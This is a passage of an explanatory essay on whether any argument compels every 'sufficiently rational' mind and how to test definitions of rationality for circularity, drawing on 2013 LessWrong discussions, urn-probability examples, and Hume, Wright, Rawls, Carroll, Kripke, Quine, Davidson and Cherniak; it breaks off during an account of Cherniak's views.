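# Defining "sufficiently rational" without circularity

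## The dispute over arguments that compel every mind

Philosophers and people who write about artificial intelligence often claim that any sufficiently rational mind would accept something in particular, such as a rule of logic, a preference for simple theories, or a moral truth. The *target argument* of such a claim is the argument, rule or belief that all these minds would supposedly accept. The *criterion* is the condition a mind must meet to count as sufficiently rational or intelligent. A *universally compelling argument* for a stated class of minds is one that would persuade every mind in that class. The class always needs to be named, because an argument can persuade every adult human but not a thermostat.

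If accepting an argument is part of the definition of "rational", then the claim that the argument compels every sufficiently rational mind is true by definition, whatever actual minds are like. "Every rational mind accepts the laws of logic", for example, becomes a statement about the word "rational". This mistake is hard to avoid. In an online argument from the autumn of 2013, people made it, noticed it and asked for a way out.

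In late October 2013, Chris Hallquist's *Why didn't people (apparently?) understand the metaethics sequence?* asked readers of LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality and AI, why so many of them had found Eliezer Yudkowsky's series of essays on metaethics confusing. Metaethics is the study of what moral claims mean and what could make them true. A commenter called byrnema mostly agreed that there are no universally compelling arguments, but still wished there were. Hallquist replied that Yudkowsky had meant the point to cover every domain, including mathematics and science, and asked why it should threaten morality if it did no harm to the objectivity of mathematics. Byrnema was baffled: "Of course there are universally compelling arguments in math and science."

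Hairyfigment pointed out that anyone can write a program that prints "2+2=5", and that no verbal argument will make it print the right answer. TheAncientGeek replied that nobody can persuade rocks either, and suspected that Hairyfigment was attacking a straw man. Both had a point, but they were considering different classes of minds.

### Why some possible mind rejects any given argument

Yudkowsky's essay *No Universally Compelling Arguments* (2008) concerns the widest class of minds, every physically possible one. Its first reason for thinking that no argument persuades them all is how many there are. Even among minds that can be specified in a trillion bits, the claim "all minds do X" has two to the trillionth power chances to be false, since one exception refutes it, while "some mind does X" has as many chances to be true.

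On its own, the counting argument shows rather little. Some generalisations over minds have no exceptions. For example, two trillion bits can specify any mind that a trillion bits can. Somebody who believes they have found a universally compelling argument also thinks they have a special reason to expect no exceptions, and counting minds does not weaken that reason.

The second and more important reason is that a mind is a physical system, and its assent to an argument is a physical event. Yudkowsky imagines a transistor whose output is +3 volts when the mind has just assented. He then imagines a second system, very like the first, but with a trapdoor under that transistor and a little grey man who climbs out at the crucial moment and sets the output to −3 volts. The second system meets the same argument and does not assent. No law of physics forbids such a system, and the same method works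 against any argument. Yudkowsky concludes that "compulsion is not a property of arguments; it is a property of minds".

Yudkowsky thinks people resist this because they picture a ghost in the machine, an inner core of reasonableness that reviews the mind's code and overrules it when given a valid argument. The same picture lies behind a common hope about justification, that a mind stripped of all its assumptions would be a perfectly neutral judge, an "ideal philosopher of perfect emptiness" who begins from nothing and accepts only what argument forces on them. Yudkowsky answers that stripping away every assumption would leave a rock, which can't be persuaded of anything, because a mind's assumptions about how to get from evidence to conclusions are part of what allows it to reach conclusions. So any mind that argument can move already has some rules built in, and another mind may have different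 ones.

In practice, he was arguing against the idea that nobody needs to program morality into an AI, because any AI will inevitably work it out. He allowed that some sequences of argument might compel every neurologically intact human, though he thought this was philosophically very different from compelling every mind. So if a class of minds is small enough, some arguments can compel all of its members.

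### Three minds that mathematics and science cannot persuade

Hallquist reread the 2008 essay after his exchange with byrnema and found that it lacked concrete examples. He gave three in his 5 November 2013 post, *No Universally Compelling Arguments in Math or Science*, drawing mostly on other essays by Yudkowsky.

The first mind does not recognise *modus ponens*, the rule that takes you from "A" and "if A then B" to "B". It accepts that it is raining and that if it is raining the street is wet, but does not conclude that the street is wet. Offering it extra premises does not help, as Lewis Carroll showed in a dialogue between Achilles and a tortoise. Philosophers worry a great deal about how to justify induction, the step from past cases to new ones. Given this problem, Hallquist saw no less reason to ask how to justify deduction.

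The second mind has an unusual *prior*, the set of probabilities a reasoner assigns before seeing the evidence. Most scientists reason as though they had something like an *Occamian prior*, which gives simpler hypotheses more probability. This mind gives them less. It is also an *anti-inductive reasoner*, which means it thinks an event less likely the more often it has happened. A mind could have either trait without the other. This mind's predictions keep failing, but it defends its prior by saying that the prior has never worked before, which it takes as a reason to expect success.

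The third mind's prior treats each observation as independent of all the others, so no amount of evidence changes what it expects next.

An urn example illustrates these last two numerically. The urn holds ten balls, each red or white. Someone draws three without replacement, and all three are red. What is the probability that the fourth is red?

An ordinary learner might start out thinking every possible number of red balls, from none to ten, equally likely. By Laplace's rule of succession, after *n* draws of which *r* were red, the probability of red on the next draw is then (*r* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After three reds in three draws, that is 4/5. Averaged over the eleven possible urns, the chance of three reds in a row is 1/4 and the chance of four in a row is 1/5, and dividing the second by the first also gives 4/5.

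An anti-inductive reasoner can reverse the rule, giving red the probability that Laplace's rule gives white, which here is 1/5. Yudkowsky's 2008 essay has the same comparison after four red balls and one white, where the probability of red is 5/7 by Laplace's rule and 2/7 by the reversed rule. The anti-inductive reasoner commits no error in probability theory. A rule that fixes the chance of red at every stage also fixes a probability for every complete sequence of draws. Those probabilities add up to one, and the reasoner revises them by Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, just as the ordinary learner does.

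As an example of a mind that never learns, Hallquist quotes Yudkowsky on what the physicist E. T. Jaynes called the "binomial monkey prior". This prior assumes that a monkey filled the urn, choosing each ball independently, with probability 1/4 of red and 3/4 of white. After three red draws, reweighting every possible content of the urn and averaging still gives a probability of 1/4 that the next ball is red, because the three drawn balls carry no information about the seven that remain.

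| Draws so far | Laplace's rule | Mirror-image rule | Binomial monkey |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| one red | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| two reds | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| three reds | 4/5 | 1/5 | 1/4 |

Hallquist, again following Yudkowsky, describes the third mind as having a maximum-entropy prior. Strictly, such a prior spreads probability evenly over all sequences of draws, so the probability of red would be 1/2 on every draw. The monkey's version favours white, but a mind using it would learn just as little from the draws.

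Either odd prior would be reasonable given the right knowledge. Someone who had watched the monkey at work ought to stay at 1/4. Someone who knew that the urn held exactly five balls of each colour ought to think red less likely after three reds, since only two of the remaining seven are red. The strange minds are strange because they reason this way about everything, without such knowledge. But all three reasoners saw the same balls and obey the laws of probability. Obeying those laws is therefore not enough to make a mind learn from experience, and something else must make the ordinary learner the reasonable one.

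Hallquist granted that minds like these would probably never evolve, and would not survive long if programmed. He found it easier to imagine a mind that gets along well in general but cannot be corrected on one question, such as a young-earth creationist whom no evidence could ever move. Nobody infers from the mere possibility of such a creationist that the age of the earth is a matter of taste. By the same reasoning, he argued, the possibility of minds that no moral argument can reach is no evidence against objective moral truth. He is right that this possibility does not count against morality in particular, since no subject commands agreement among all possible minds. But his argument does not show that moral questions have objective answers in the way that geological questions do.

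### Which minds have to agree

A commenter on Hallquist's post wrote that people were using "universally compelling" in two senses. In the first, an argument has to convince even a rock, a mind without modus ponens, or one with anti-inductive priors, and no field has arguments like that. In the second, it has to persuade any "sufficiently sane/intelligent" mind. The commenter expected all such minds to eventually accept relativity and quantum mechanics, or whatever the true laws of physics turn out to be, but expected no argument to persuade a sane and intelligent paperclip maximiser, an imagined agent that wants only paperclips, to value life or justice. Hallquist was using the first sense, while the people he hoped to reassure were worried about the second.

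This reply seriously weakens Hallquist's comparison, because in the second sense physics passes the test and morality fails it. The reply also fits what byrnema had meant all along. Byrnema explained in the same thread that only a "logical" mind needs convincing, meaning one that would update on sound epistemology. But the reply depends heavily on the phrase "sufficiently sane/intelligent", which the commenter had not defined.

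Nick Tarleton agreed with Hallquist's message but was unsure whether things with a monkey prior or an anti-inductive prior, or things that implement nothing like modus ponens at any level, should be called "minds". For modus ponens, he required only that some process in the creature work the way modus ponens does, even if the creature does nothing interesting with spoken or written propositions. This requirement has some merit, because if a creature never infers anything from its beliefs, it is hard to see what calling them "beliefs" adds.

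A further commenter objected to the two replies taken together. "Sufficiently sane/intelligent" seemed to mean only that a mind implements modus ponens, has inductive priors and so on. One could follow Tarleton and define anything that falls short as not a mind, but then the thesis is that any mind unconvinced by the arguments we think should convince everyone is not a mind. The commenter wrote, "That seems like a dodge, at best." This is a little unfair to Tarleton, who had voiced a doubt about three peculiar cases and was not defending a thesis. The objection still holds, because the same move would protect any claim at all, as a later comment showed by applying it to the claim that ice cream is delicious.

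The suspicion had come up a few days before this thread, in Hallquist's October discussion. A commenter called Ishaan wrote that rational agents ought to converge on what physics is, and Eugine_Nier answered, "Only because that's considered part of the definition of 'rational agent'." Ishaan more or less accepted the charge and saw no harm in it, since offering something an argument already treats it as an agent with at least a partial grasp of how to reason. Nobody argues with completely insensible things, which are objects rather than agents.

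That excludes rocks and programs that print "2+2=5", but not the mirror-image reasoner at the urn, who takes in evidence, follows the rules for updating on it and arrives at 1/5. Excluding this reasoner for disagreeing with Laplace would be circular if the aim is to show that all rational minds agree with Laplace, so the exclusion needs a different reason.

Philosophers have a related dispute about the arguments they address to one another. *Knockdown Arguments* (Ballantyne 2013) examines David Lewis and Peter van Inwagen's contention that philosophy has no "knockdown" arguments, which is in tension with how often philosophers write as though they had proved their conclusions. Here too, philosophers need to specify the audience, because an argument that no competent philosopher could resist may still fail to persuade other philosophers. Anyone who wants to save a favourite proof can set the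 standard of competence high enough to exclude those who resist it.

The commenter who complained of a dodge ended by asking whether there are other criteria for sanity and intelligence, "ones not motivated by the matter of (allegedly) universally compelling arguments". Several people replied with suggestions, including a tendency to reach true conclusions and success at getting what one wants.

If one of these conditions holds up, "all rational minds agree on X" can be a discovery. Someone could state the condition, work out which minds meet it, and learn whether they all accept induction. That result would support predictions about minds nobody has met yet. If none holds up, the claim is only a decision about whom to call rational, and it gives no grounds for predicting what an unfamiliar mind will accept. The contrast between physics and morality would also depend on that decision. If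 "sane" is defined to include the habits of inference that lead to relativity but exclude any that might lead to justice, the definition guarantees that sane minds will converge on relativity and not on justice. A moralist could get the opposite result just as easily by including concern for others in the definition.

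## How to test a definition of rationality for circularity

The first step is to write the claim out in full as "every mind that meets R accepts A", where R is the criterion and A is the target argument. People seldom do this. Somebody who says that any sane mind prefers simple theories has named A but left R to the word "sane", and there is nothing to test until a condition replaces that word. With both written down, a critic can ask four questions:

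1. Does R mention A, or something equivalent to A?
2. Does R yield A by meaning alone, or only together with further facts?
3. Would anyone have included each clause of R without wanting A?
4. Can anyone tell which minds meet R without using A?

### What the questions catch

A criterion R is *circular in content* if it includes acceptance of A, openly or under another name. When A is modus ponens, "a rational mind reasons logically, for instance by modus ponens" includes it openly. Disguised cases are harder to catch. Suppose that A is the preference for simple theories and R requires "a reasonable prior". If "reasonable" can only be explained as "favouring simpler hypotheses", then R includes A under another name.

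Words of praise cause much of the trouble over meaning, and "rational" is one of them. In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), Hume noted that writers of every age applaud justice and prudence. He attributed part of this agreement to language, since the word "virtue" implies praise in any tongue. On his account, whoever invented the word "charity" and used it in a good sense had already taught people to be charitable. People agree less about particular acts. Similarly, nearly everyone will grant that a rational mind believes what it ought to believe, but this leaves open whether it ought to expect a red ball after three reds.

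A claim can be true by meaning alone and still be informative. If a mind's degrees of belief obey the laws of probability, it never thinks "it will rain and the bus will be late" is more likely than "it will rain". This result isn't one of the laws but follows from them by a short proof, so someone who hasn't seen the proof learns something from it. But they learn about the laws of probability. To know that a particular stranger's beliefs obey those laws, they would already have to know that the stranger doesn't make this mistake.

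A criterion is *circular in motive* if the only reason to include one of its clauses is that the clause delivers A. A clause passes this test if there is a reason for it that would appeal to someone with no stake in A. The author's original motive doesn't matter, because people often add a clause for a bad reason and later find a good one. A criterion is *circular in application* if one has to rely on A to tell which minds meet it.

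A definition can be circular in content or in motive without being both. In the 2013 thread, Nick Tarleton suggested that a thing which implements nothing like modus ponens may not be a mind. This is circular in content if the aim is to show that all minds use modus ponens, but it need not be circular in motive, because the link between belief and inference gives a separate reason for it. Suppose instead that someone wants all rational minds to accept induction, suspects that evolution weeds out those that do not, and therefore adds "and natural selection produced it" to the definition. This clause is circular only in motive, since it neither mentions induction nor entails it, and a biologist could check it from the creature's ancestry.

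"Tends to reach true conclusions" names no particular conclusion, and people have plenty of reasons to want it. But a commenter in the thread asked whether the paperclip maximiser, which reaches no true conclusions about morality, would then count as insufficiently sane. Another replied that the maximiser knows what is moral but does not care. If it did give different answers to moral questions, though, anyone marking them would need a list of the correct answers, and that list would include A if A is a moral principle. The criterion is much easier to apply to questions about tomorrow's weather.

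The test of application needs care when A is a basic rule of inference, such as modus ponens. Anyone working out whether a mind meets any criterion will use modus ponens. That makes a defence of modus ponens rule-circular at worst, meaning that it uses the rule without taking it as a premise. The narrower fault to look for is counting a mind's rejection of A as proof that it fails R. David Christensen's Independence principle similarly restricts how people may discount those who disagree with them.

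### The substitution test

The commenter who had called the manoeuvre a dodge then parodied it. In the parody, a mind that does not agree that ice cream is delicious must lack some property needed to find it delicious, and without that property it hardly counts as a mind. The commenter left the property blank, which is part of the joke, because the argument doesn't depend on what the property is.

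The *substitution test* turns this parody into a procedure. One replaces A throughout a defence of R with an arbitrary argument or belief, then checks whether the defence works as well as before. If so, the defence does not depend on A. "A mind that rejects induction lacks what it takes to appreciate induction, so it is not rational" fails, because it works equally well with "ice cream" in place of "induction". Tarleton's defence passes, because "a creature that never infers anything has no beliefs" has some plausibility, while "a creature that dislikes ice cream has no beliefs" has none.

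A defence that passes the test is relevant but not necessarily sound. Tarleton's reason also fails to exclude the mirror-image reasoner at the urn, whom a defender of scientific reasoning would want to exclude. The test applies to individual defences, so a criterion with one hopeless defence may still have a better one.

The same commenter quoted a passage from *Roadside Picnic*, a novel by Arkady and Boris Strugatsky, in which someone asks how a human and an extraterrestrial would each discover that the other is intelligent. A scientist replies that everything he has read about this is circular: if aliens are capable of contact, they are intelligent, and if they are intelligent, they are capable of contact. A reader can't identify an intelligent alien from these two statements, though each seems informative on its own.

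### Two objections, and what a bad motive costs

One participant in the thread objected that it is never viciously circular to argue that an entity which meets all the criteria for being an X is an X. This is correct. A registrar who checks that a man is unmarried can properly record him as a bachelor. But if the registrar then surveys the recorded bachelors and finds that they are all unmarried, the result is not evidence that single life is attractive, because only unmarried men were recorded in the first place. Similarly, people may define rational minds as those that accept induction and classify minds by that definition, but they cannot then cite the fact that all rational minds accept induction as evidence for induction.

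An author's motive for choosing R does not affect whether "Every mind that meets R accepts A" is true, and somebody who wrote R in bad faith may have found a real regularity. Motive can still affect whether R is a good definition, because a bad motive removes the claim's force as evidence for A. People usually cite the agreement of rational minds to support A, and agreement supports A only if it would have been less likely had A been mistaken.

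Suppose ten judges consider an argument separately, and each has a 90 per cent chance of accepting it if it is sound and a 50 per cent chance if it is not. All ten accept a sound argument about 35 per cent of the time and an unsound one about 0.1 per cent of the time, so a unanimous verdict is over 350 times as likely if the argument is sound. If the organiser instead picked the ten because they accept the argument, unanimity was certain whether or not it is sound, so it should change nobody's mind. Milder tampering also weakens the evidence. If the organiser assembles the panel fairly but is prepared to declare up to two dissenters incompetent, unanimity among those who remain is only about 17 times as likely for a sound argument as for an unsound one.

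If a clause is suspicious, the next step is to look for an independent reason to include it. If somebody finds one, the agreement of the minds that meet R again supports A. If nobody does, "every mind that meets R accepts A" may still be true, but A needs support from something other than that agreement.

### Wright's requirements on best judges

Philosophers met a version of this problem long before anyone worried about the priors of artificial minds. In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates and Euthyphro agree that the gods love all and only pious acts, and disagree over whether the gods' love makes an act pious or merely responds to its piety. Crispin Wright (1988), in *Moral Values, Projection and Secondary Qualities*, and in later work, asked when the opinions of the best judges could settle a matter in the way Euthyphro supposed. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary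 Qualities* gives the form of statement that Wright tests. For colour it is:

If conditions C hold, then x is red if and only if S judges that x is red.

C describes both the observer S and the circumstances. The statement may be true because the judgements of such observers determine which things are red, or because such observers are good at detecting redness that exists independently of their judgements. Wright sets several conditions for the first reading, two of which apply directly to definitions of rationality.

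One test is substantiality, which requires C to describe the judge and the circumstances in detail and not amount to "whatever it takes to get the answer right". *An Epistemology for the Platonist?* (Piazza, 2011) gives an example that fails this test, in which C holds when conditions are good enough to guarantee that people judge every truth about colour to be true. A statement containing that clause can hardly be false, but it gives no guidance on how to look at a colour. Wright's own conditions for colour are ordinary. The surface is in full view, fairly still and not too far away, in the kind of light found outdoors and out of shadow at noon on a cloudy summer's day. The observer is attentive, has normal eyesight and possesses the concept. Wright chose statistically normal conditions over "ideal" ones because "ideal" would probably turn out to mean "such as to produce correct judgements".

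The other requirement is independence, which means that C must not presuppose any facts of the kind the judgements are supposed to settle. Colour meets this requirement because one can specify daylight and good eyesight without first deciding what colour anything is. Shape has difficulty meeting it. The lecture notes *Wright on response-dependence and self-knowledge* (2004) explain that nobody can judge a solid object's shape properly from a single glance, so the observer has to look from several sides, which takes time. C must then require that the object keeps its shape while the observer walks round it, which assumes that the object has a shape before the best judge has given an opinion.

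Wright considered a solution in which several observers stand around the object and look at it at the same moment. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought this might restore independence but that shape would still fail for another reason. Measuring with rulers and protractors is a more authoritative test of squareness than looking, and only experience can show that careful looking and careful measuring agree, so good observers detect an object's shape rather than determine it.

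Piazza points out that failing independence is a different fault from giving a circular definition, because Wright was not trying to define "red" in other terms. The fault is inconsistency. Someone who says that best opinion determines the colours of things, but relies on already settled colours to explain which opinion is best, contradicts the original claim. A definition of rationality that fails independence creates the same problem for someone who thinks an argument is good *because* rational minds accept it, but not for someone who thinks rational minds *detect* arguments that are already good.

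That second position has another problem, which the *Wright on response-dependence and self-knowledge* notes attribute to the philosopher Mark Johnston. "John believes the apple is red because it is red" is a good explanation. If being red consisted in what attentive observers believe, the explanation would reduce to something like "John believes it because attentive observers, John among them, believe it". Likewise, if the soundness of A consisted in its acceptance by rational minds, we could not explain why they accept it by saying that it is sound.

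"Whatever it takes" clauses can look harmless. In his account of people's knowledge of their own intentions, Wright needed the judge to be free of self-deception. But the list of things that might deceive people about their intentions is endless, and excluding all of them comes close to excluding every way of being wrong. "Free of bias" and "not confused" often work the same way in definitions of rationality. Wright's remedy was to drop the clause and presume that people are not deceiving themselves unless there is evidence that they are. Miller (2009), in *Primary qualities, secondary qualities and the truth about intention*, in effect applies a substitution test to this defence, objecting that it would serve equally well to show that judgement settles shape, which Wright needed to deny.

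### Hume's true judges

Hume needed a standard for works of art although he believed that beauty exists only in the minds that contemplate them. His standard was the joint verdict of "true judges", who have five marks: strong sense, delicacy of sentiment, practice, experience in comparing works, and freedom from prejudice. He expected people to ask how to tell such critics from pretenders. He answered that whether someone has these marks is a question of fact, not of sentiment, and that people must argue it out as they do other disputed facts.

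Critics have long accused Hume of circularity. Peter Kivy's essay *Breaking the Circle*, reprinted in Babich (2019), *Reading David Hume's "Of the Standard of Taste"*, states the charge in three steps: good works of art are those that good critics approve, good critics are those with the five qualities, and people with the five qualities are those who approve good works of art. Kivy replied by examining each quality separately. For Hume, practice is frequent contemplation of some kind of beauty, and comparison sets different degrees of excellence side by side, so Kivy conceded that nobody could verify either without already knowing which works are beautiful. The other three can be identified outside criticism. A fair-minded person is fair about neighbours as well as poems, and we can judge someone's intelligence without knowing what they like to read. Delicacy of taste seemed harder to identify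 this way, but Kivy thought it went along with delicacy of passion, a general emotional sensitivity that people show in ordinary life.

Windsor (2023), in *Not Circular*, thinks Kivy conceded too much about practice and comparison and claimed too much about delicacy. Practice and comparison require only a sufficient number and variety of works, including bad ones, and anyone can count those. Delicacy is the real difficulty. Hume recommended cultivating a delicate taste as a consolation for the sorrows that a delicate passion brings, which suggests that a person can have the passion without the taste. And if delicacy means noticing the features that make a work beautiful, one seems to need a list of those features before one can identify who has it.

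In a story Hume took from *Don Quixote*, two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen taste a hogshead of wine. One tastes a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron, and everybody laughs at them until someone empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong. The key is evidence of their good taste that doesn't depend on anyone else's taste. Windsor argues that the test of time provides similar evidence for works of art. Homer pleased readers in Athens and Rome two thousand years ago and still pleased readers in Paris and London in Hume's day. People can draw general rules about what pleases from works that last like this, and then check whether a critic notices the same qualities when they are faint or mixed with others. If true judges also decided the rules, the definition would be circular again.

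This answers the logical charge, provided that critics have no special say in which works last. Windsor quotes James Noxon, who doubted that works survive except through the admiration of those who care most about art. Windsor replies that masterpieces owe their standing to uniform consent, in which no group's opinion counts more than another's. This reply seems a little hasty, since the public can't consent to a play that nobody copied. Windsor also admits that the test can be slow and erratic. Caravaggio, for example, was out of favour from the mid-seventeenth century until the early twentieth.

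Another defence of Hume, which Windsor attributes to Jeffrey Wieand, is that the circle affects only how people identify true judges. Such judges might exist, and their verdicts might make things beautiful, even if nobody could find them. In the terms used here, the criterion would be circular in application but not in content. Windsor answers that this would make the standard useless in practice and leave no reason to believe it exists. Likewise, if the only sign that a mind is rational is that it accepts A, appealing to what rational minds accept can't help anyone who is unsure about A.

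### Rawls's competent judges

In 1951 John Rawls, later famous for his theory of justice, set out to find principles for settling conflicts of interest by studying the judgements of competent people. His *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (Rawls 1951) requires four characteristics of a competent moral judge:

- **Intelligence**, of the kind that intelligence tests measure, and no more than the normal amount.
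- **Knowledge** of the world and of the usual consequences of actions, together with the facts of the case at hand.
- **Reasonableness**, which includes a willingness to use the criteria of inductive logic, a habit of looking for reasons on both sides, an open mind, and an effort to allow for one's own biases.
- **Sympathetic knowledge** of the interests in conflict, either from experience or by imagination, and the capacity to weigh each with the care one would give it if it were one's own.

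Rawls kept moral principles out of the list because he wanted to be able to say that one ground for accepting a principle is that competent judges seem to apply it intuitively. If a competent judge were by definition someone who applies that principle, he wrote, "this reasoning would be circular". He also excluded judgements that people had reached by consciously and systematically applying an ethical principle, because judgements that a principle helped to produce are not a fair test of it.

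He also gave a reason for each item on the list. Experience shows, he argued, that people need intelligence, knowledge and the habits of a good investigator to come to know anything. Rawls contrasted this with ideologies, which attribute competence to a race, a class or an institution because of characteristics that have no known connection with knowing. His reasons are therefore meant to appeal to someone with no stake in the resulting principles, as the question about motive requires.

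How well the list does depends on A. If A is a principle about the fair distribution of food, the clause on inductive logic is harmless. If A is induction itself, the clause makes the definition circular in content, and the agreement of Rawls's competent judges can't help show that all reasonable people accept induction. The clause on sympathy has a similar weakness. Giving other people's interests the same care as one's own is already much of what impartial morality asks for, so the judges' agreement would be poor evidence that impartiality is correct. It could still be decent evidence on questions that impartial people dispute. Because a criterion's circularity depends on the target argument, a definition that has passed with one argument needs testing again with the next.

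Alican (2017), in *Rawls's Justification Model for Ethics*, complains that a procedure Rawls advertised as objective kept confirming Rawls's own liberal outlook. This is a reason for suspicion but little more, because a sound procedure would also keep giving the same answer if that answer were right, as Alican allows. The complaint about one clause is stronger. Rawls counts a judgement as "considered" only if competent judges at other times and places have decided similar cases the same way. He had an independent reason for this clause, which is that a verdict deserves little confidence when competent people are divided over it. Even so, the clause makes it true by definition that competent judges broadly agree in their considered judgements, so their agreement cannot count as a finding.

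### A bad definition and a better one

The urn with ten balls is a convenient test case for comparing two definitions of a mind that is sufficiently rational about urns. Let A be the rule "after drawing three balls of one colour, bet that the fourth is the same colour".

An example of a bad definition is that an agent is sufficiently rational if its beliefs obey the laws of probability and it has a sensible prior, meaning one that makes a colour more probable the more often it has turned up.

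A better definition is that a mind is sufficiently rational if no other way of guessing the fourth ball from the first three would be right more often across the urns it actually faces.

| Question | Bad definition | Better definition |
|---|---|---|
| Does R mention A or an equivalent? | Yes, under the name "sensible prior" | No, only guesses and how often they are right |
| Does R yield A by meaning alone? | Yes | No, it depends on how someone filled the urns |
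| Would anyone include each clause without wanting A? | The laws of probability, yes; the sensible prior, hardly | Yes, anyone who wanted to guess well |
| Can anyone apply R without using A? | No, one checks whether the mind expects runs to continue | Yes for past guesses, by counting |

The second row shows most clearly in figures. Suppose that the ordinary learner bets on whichever colour Laplace's rule makes likelier, that the mirror-image reasoner bets on the other, and that the reasoner with the monkey prior always bets on white. Their long-run scores depend on the urns:

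| How someone filled the urns | Ordinary learner | Mirror-image reasoner | Monkey prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every number of reds equally likely | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| Always five of each colour | 40% | 60% | 50% |
| By the monkey, 1/4 red | 67% | 33% | 75% |

The highest score in each row is also the best that any way of guessing could achieve on those urns. Under the better definition, it is therefore a discovery that sufficiently rational minds accept A where the urns vary evenly and reject it where every urn holds five of each. Under the bad definition, the ordinary learner counts as sufficiently rational in all three rows, even though another reasoner guesses better in two of them.

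The better definition has weak points too. Counting past guesses requires no assumption about whether runs continue, but concluding that the winner so far will go on winning relies on induction, so the definition would avoid circularity less well if A were induction in general. Someone also has to choose which urns count. If they chose the evenly varied ones because the ordinary learner wins on them, they would move the circular clause from the description of the mind to the description of the test.

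## Defining a mind by the inferences it must make

The least demanding proposed criterion is being a mind. Its defenders argue that something which never reasons by modus ponens has no beliefs, and that something with no beliefs is not a mind. If both claims are true, every mind accepts modus ponens, without the need for a qualifier like "sane" or "sufficiently intelligent". Nick Tarleton's doubt in the 2013 thread was a brief version of this argument. To judge the longer versions, we first need to know what it means to accept a rule of logic.

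### Carroll's regress

Lewis Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), has the Tortoise dictate two steps from Euclid and their conclusion, which Achilles writes in a notebook. With Carroll's letters, they are roughly:

- (A) Things equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- (B) Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- (Z) Those two sides are equal to each other.

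The Tortoise accepts A and B, but not the conditional "if A and B are true, Z must be true", and challenges Achilles to force it by logic to accept Z. Achilles writes the conditional down as C and the Tortoise grants it, but says it could accept A, B and C and still fail to see that "if A and B and C are true, Z must be true". Achilles writes this down as D, the Tortoise grants it, and Achilles declares that Logic will now force it to accept Z. The Tortoise replies that anything Logic tells it is worth writing down, so Achilles has to add E. Some months later, the Tortoise has counted a thousand and one steps and expects several million more.

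The Tortoise accepts every premise Achilles writes down: first A and B, then C, which states that Z follows from A and B, then another stating that Z follows from all three. But it never draws the conclusion Z, and another premise can't make it do so. A reader who goes straight from A and B to Z never needed C. Inferring is something a mind does, and no number of accepted premises can replace it. Peter Winch drew this lesson in *The Idea of a Social Science* (1958), where he described learning to infer as learning to do something.

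"Accepts modus ponens" can therefore mean two things. A person may endorse the rule as a true statement about logic, or may infer "B" from "A" and "if A then B" when it matters. Small children make such inferences long before they could endorse the rule. Only making the inferences is plausibly connected with having beliefs.

Yudkowsky made the same point about machinery in *A Priori* (2007). A mind that doesn't implement modus ponens can accept "A" and "if A then B" without ever producing "B". He compared justifying the rule to such a mind with arguing a rock into becoming a mind. Natural selection made brains out of matter that was not a brain, so a brain can work well even though its rules didn't come from an argument.

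### Whether anyone can adopt a basic rule

The adoption problem, as it is now known, is whether a creature that lacked modus ponens could learn the rule from a teacher who stated it. Saul Kripke raised the problem in lectures in 1974, and Romina Padró developed it in her dissertation *What the Tortoise Said to Kripke* (2015).

Kripke's main example is the step from a general statement to one of its instances. A man who has never made this step might believe that all ravens are black but draw no conclusion about the raven in the next room. Even if a teacher tells him that every general statement implies each of its instances, and he believes the teacher, he can't apply this principle to the statement about ravens. The principle is itself a general statement, so applying it would require the same step from general to particular that he can't make.

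Modus ponens raises the same difficulty. Suppose a pupil who lacks it accepts the instruction "if you hold A and also hold 'if A then B', conclude B". Even after noticing that the condition is met, the pupil needs modus ponens to get from the instruction to the conclusion. Only someone who already infers by the rule, and so has no need to adopt it, can follow the instruction.

Kripke was arguing against W. V. Quine's view that people can revise logic in light of evidence, much as they revise physics. Paul Boghossian and Crispin Wright, in *Kripke, Quine, the "Adoption Problem" and the Empirical Conception of Logic* (2024), replied that Kripke's argument rests on natural assumptions that a Quinean can resist. They built a different version of the argument, which still makes it hard to see how anyone could freely adopt certain basic rules. Michael Devitt and Jillian Rose Roberts, in *Changing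 Our Logic* (2024), defended Quine by treating a change of logic as a change in inferential practice, closer to acquiring a skill than to applying a principle.

This second reply fits what Carroll showed. If inferring is something people do, practice or surgery might instil it where instruction fails. The adoption problem rules out only instruction as a way of acquiring a basic rule, though that is the way that matters to people who hope to argue every mind into agreement. It does not show that a creature without the rule has no mind. Kripke's man could presumably still find his way home and know that he was hungry, although it is less clear that he believes all ravens are black.

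### Quine and Davidson on making sense of a stranger

Quine and Donald Davidson gave a reason to think we could never find a thoroughly illogical believer. In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine imagined a linguist translating an unknown language using only what its speakers say and do. If the linguist reported that a tribe sincerely asserted "it is raining and it is not raining", Quine thought it far more likely that the linguist had mistranslated a word. The linguist can identify the word for "and" only by its use, for instance because speakers assent to a compound sentence when they would assent to both its parts. If the tribe doesn't use a word that way, the linguist has no good reason to translate it as "and". Christopher Cherniak's *Minimal Rationality* (1981) quotes Quine's maxim that "fair translation preserves logical laws".

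Davidson extended the argument from logical words to all of a person's thought. Someone interpreting a stranger's sentence has to work out both what it means and what the stranger believes. Knowing either would help settle the other, but the interpreter starts out knowing neither. Davidson argued that the interpreter must assume the stranger is mostly right and mostly consistent, then look for meanings that fit. Without this assumption, the interpreter would have no reason to prefer one set of meanings to another. Davidson concluded that anyone who credits a creature with beliefs is committed to finding "a large degree of rationality and consistency" in it.

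If this is right, no one could identify a creature as having beliefs while finding that it constantly broke the laws of logic. But an interpreter who retranslates every apparent breach of logic will never record one, so the report that all known believers are logical then describes the interpreter's policy. In the previous section's terms, the criterion becomes circular in application. Davidson's phrase "a large degree" allows some real breaches, so a largely logical creature could still break one particular rule, such as modus ponens.

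### Cherniak's minimal rationality

Cherniak thought that Davidson, despite that phrase, still demanded something close to perfect consistency. He asked how much logic a creature needs in order to have beliefs, and began with how people use beliefs to predict each other. In one story, Sherlock Holmes wants to find a hidden photograph, so he has Watson throw a smoke bomb and shout "fire". The owner runs straight to the hiding place. Holmes could predict this because he assumed that she wanted to keep the photograph safe, believed fire would destroy it, and would act accordingly.

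Cherniak compared three views of what such predictions require:

- **No logic at all.** On this view a person believes whatever he or she would assent to, and need not infer or do anything as a result. Crediting people with beliefs would then tell us almost nothing about what they will do.
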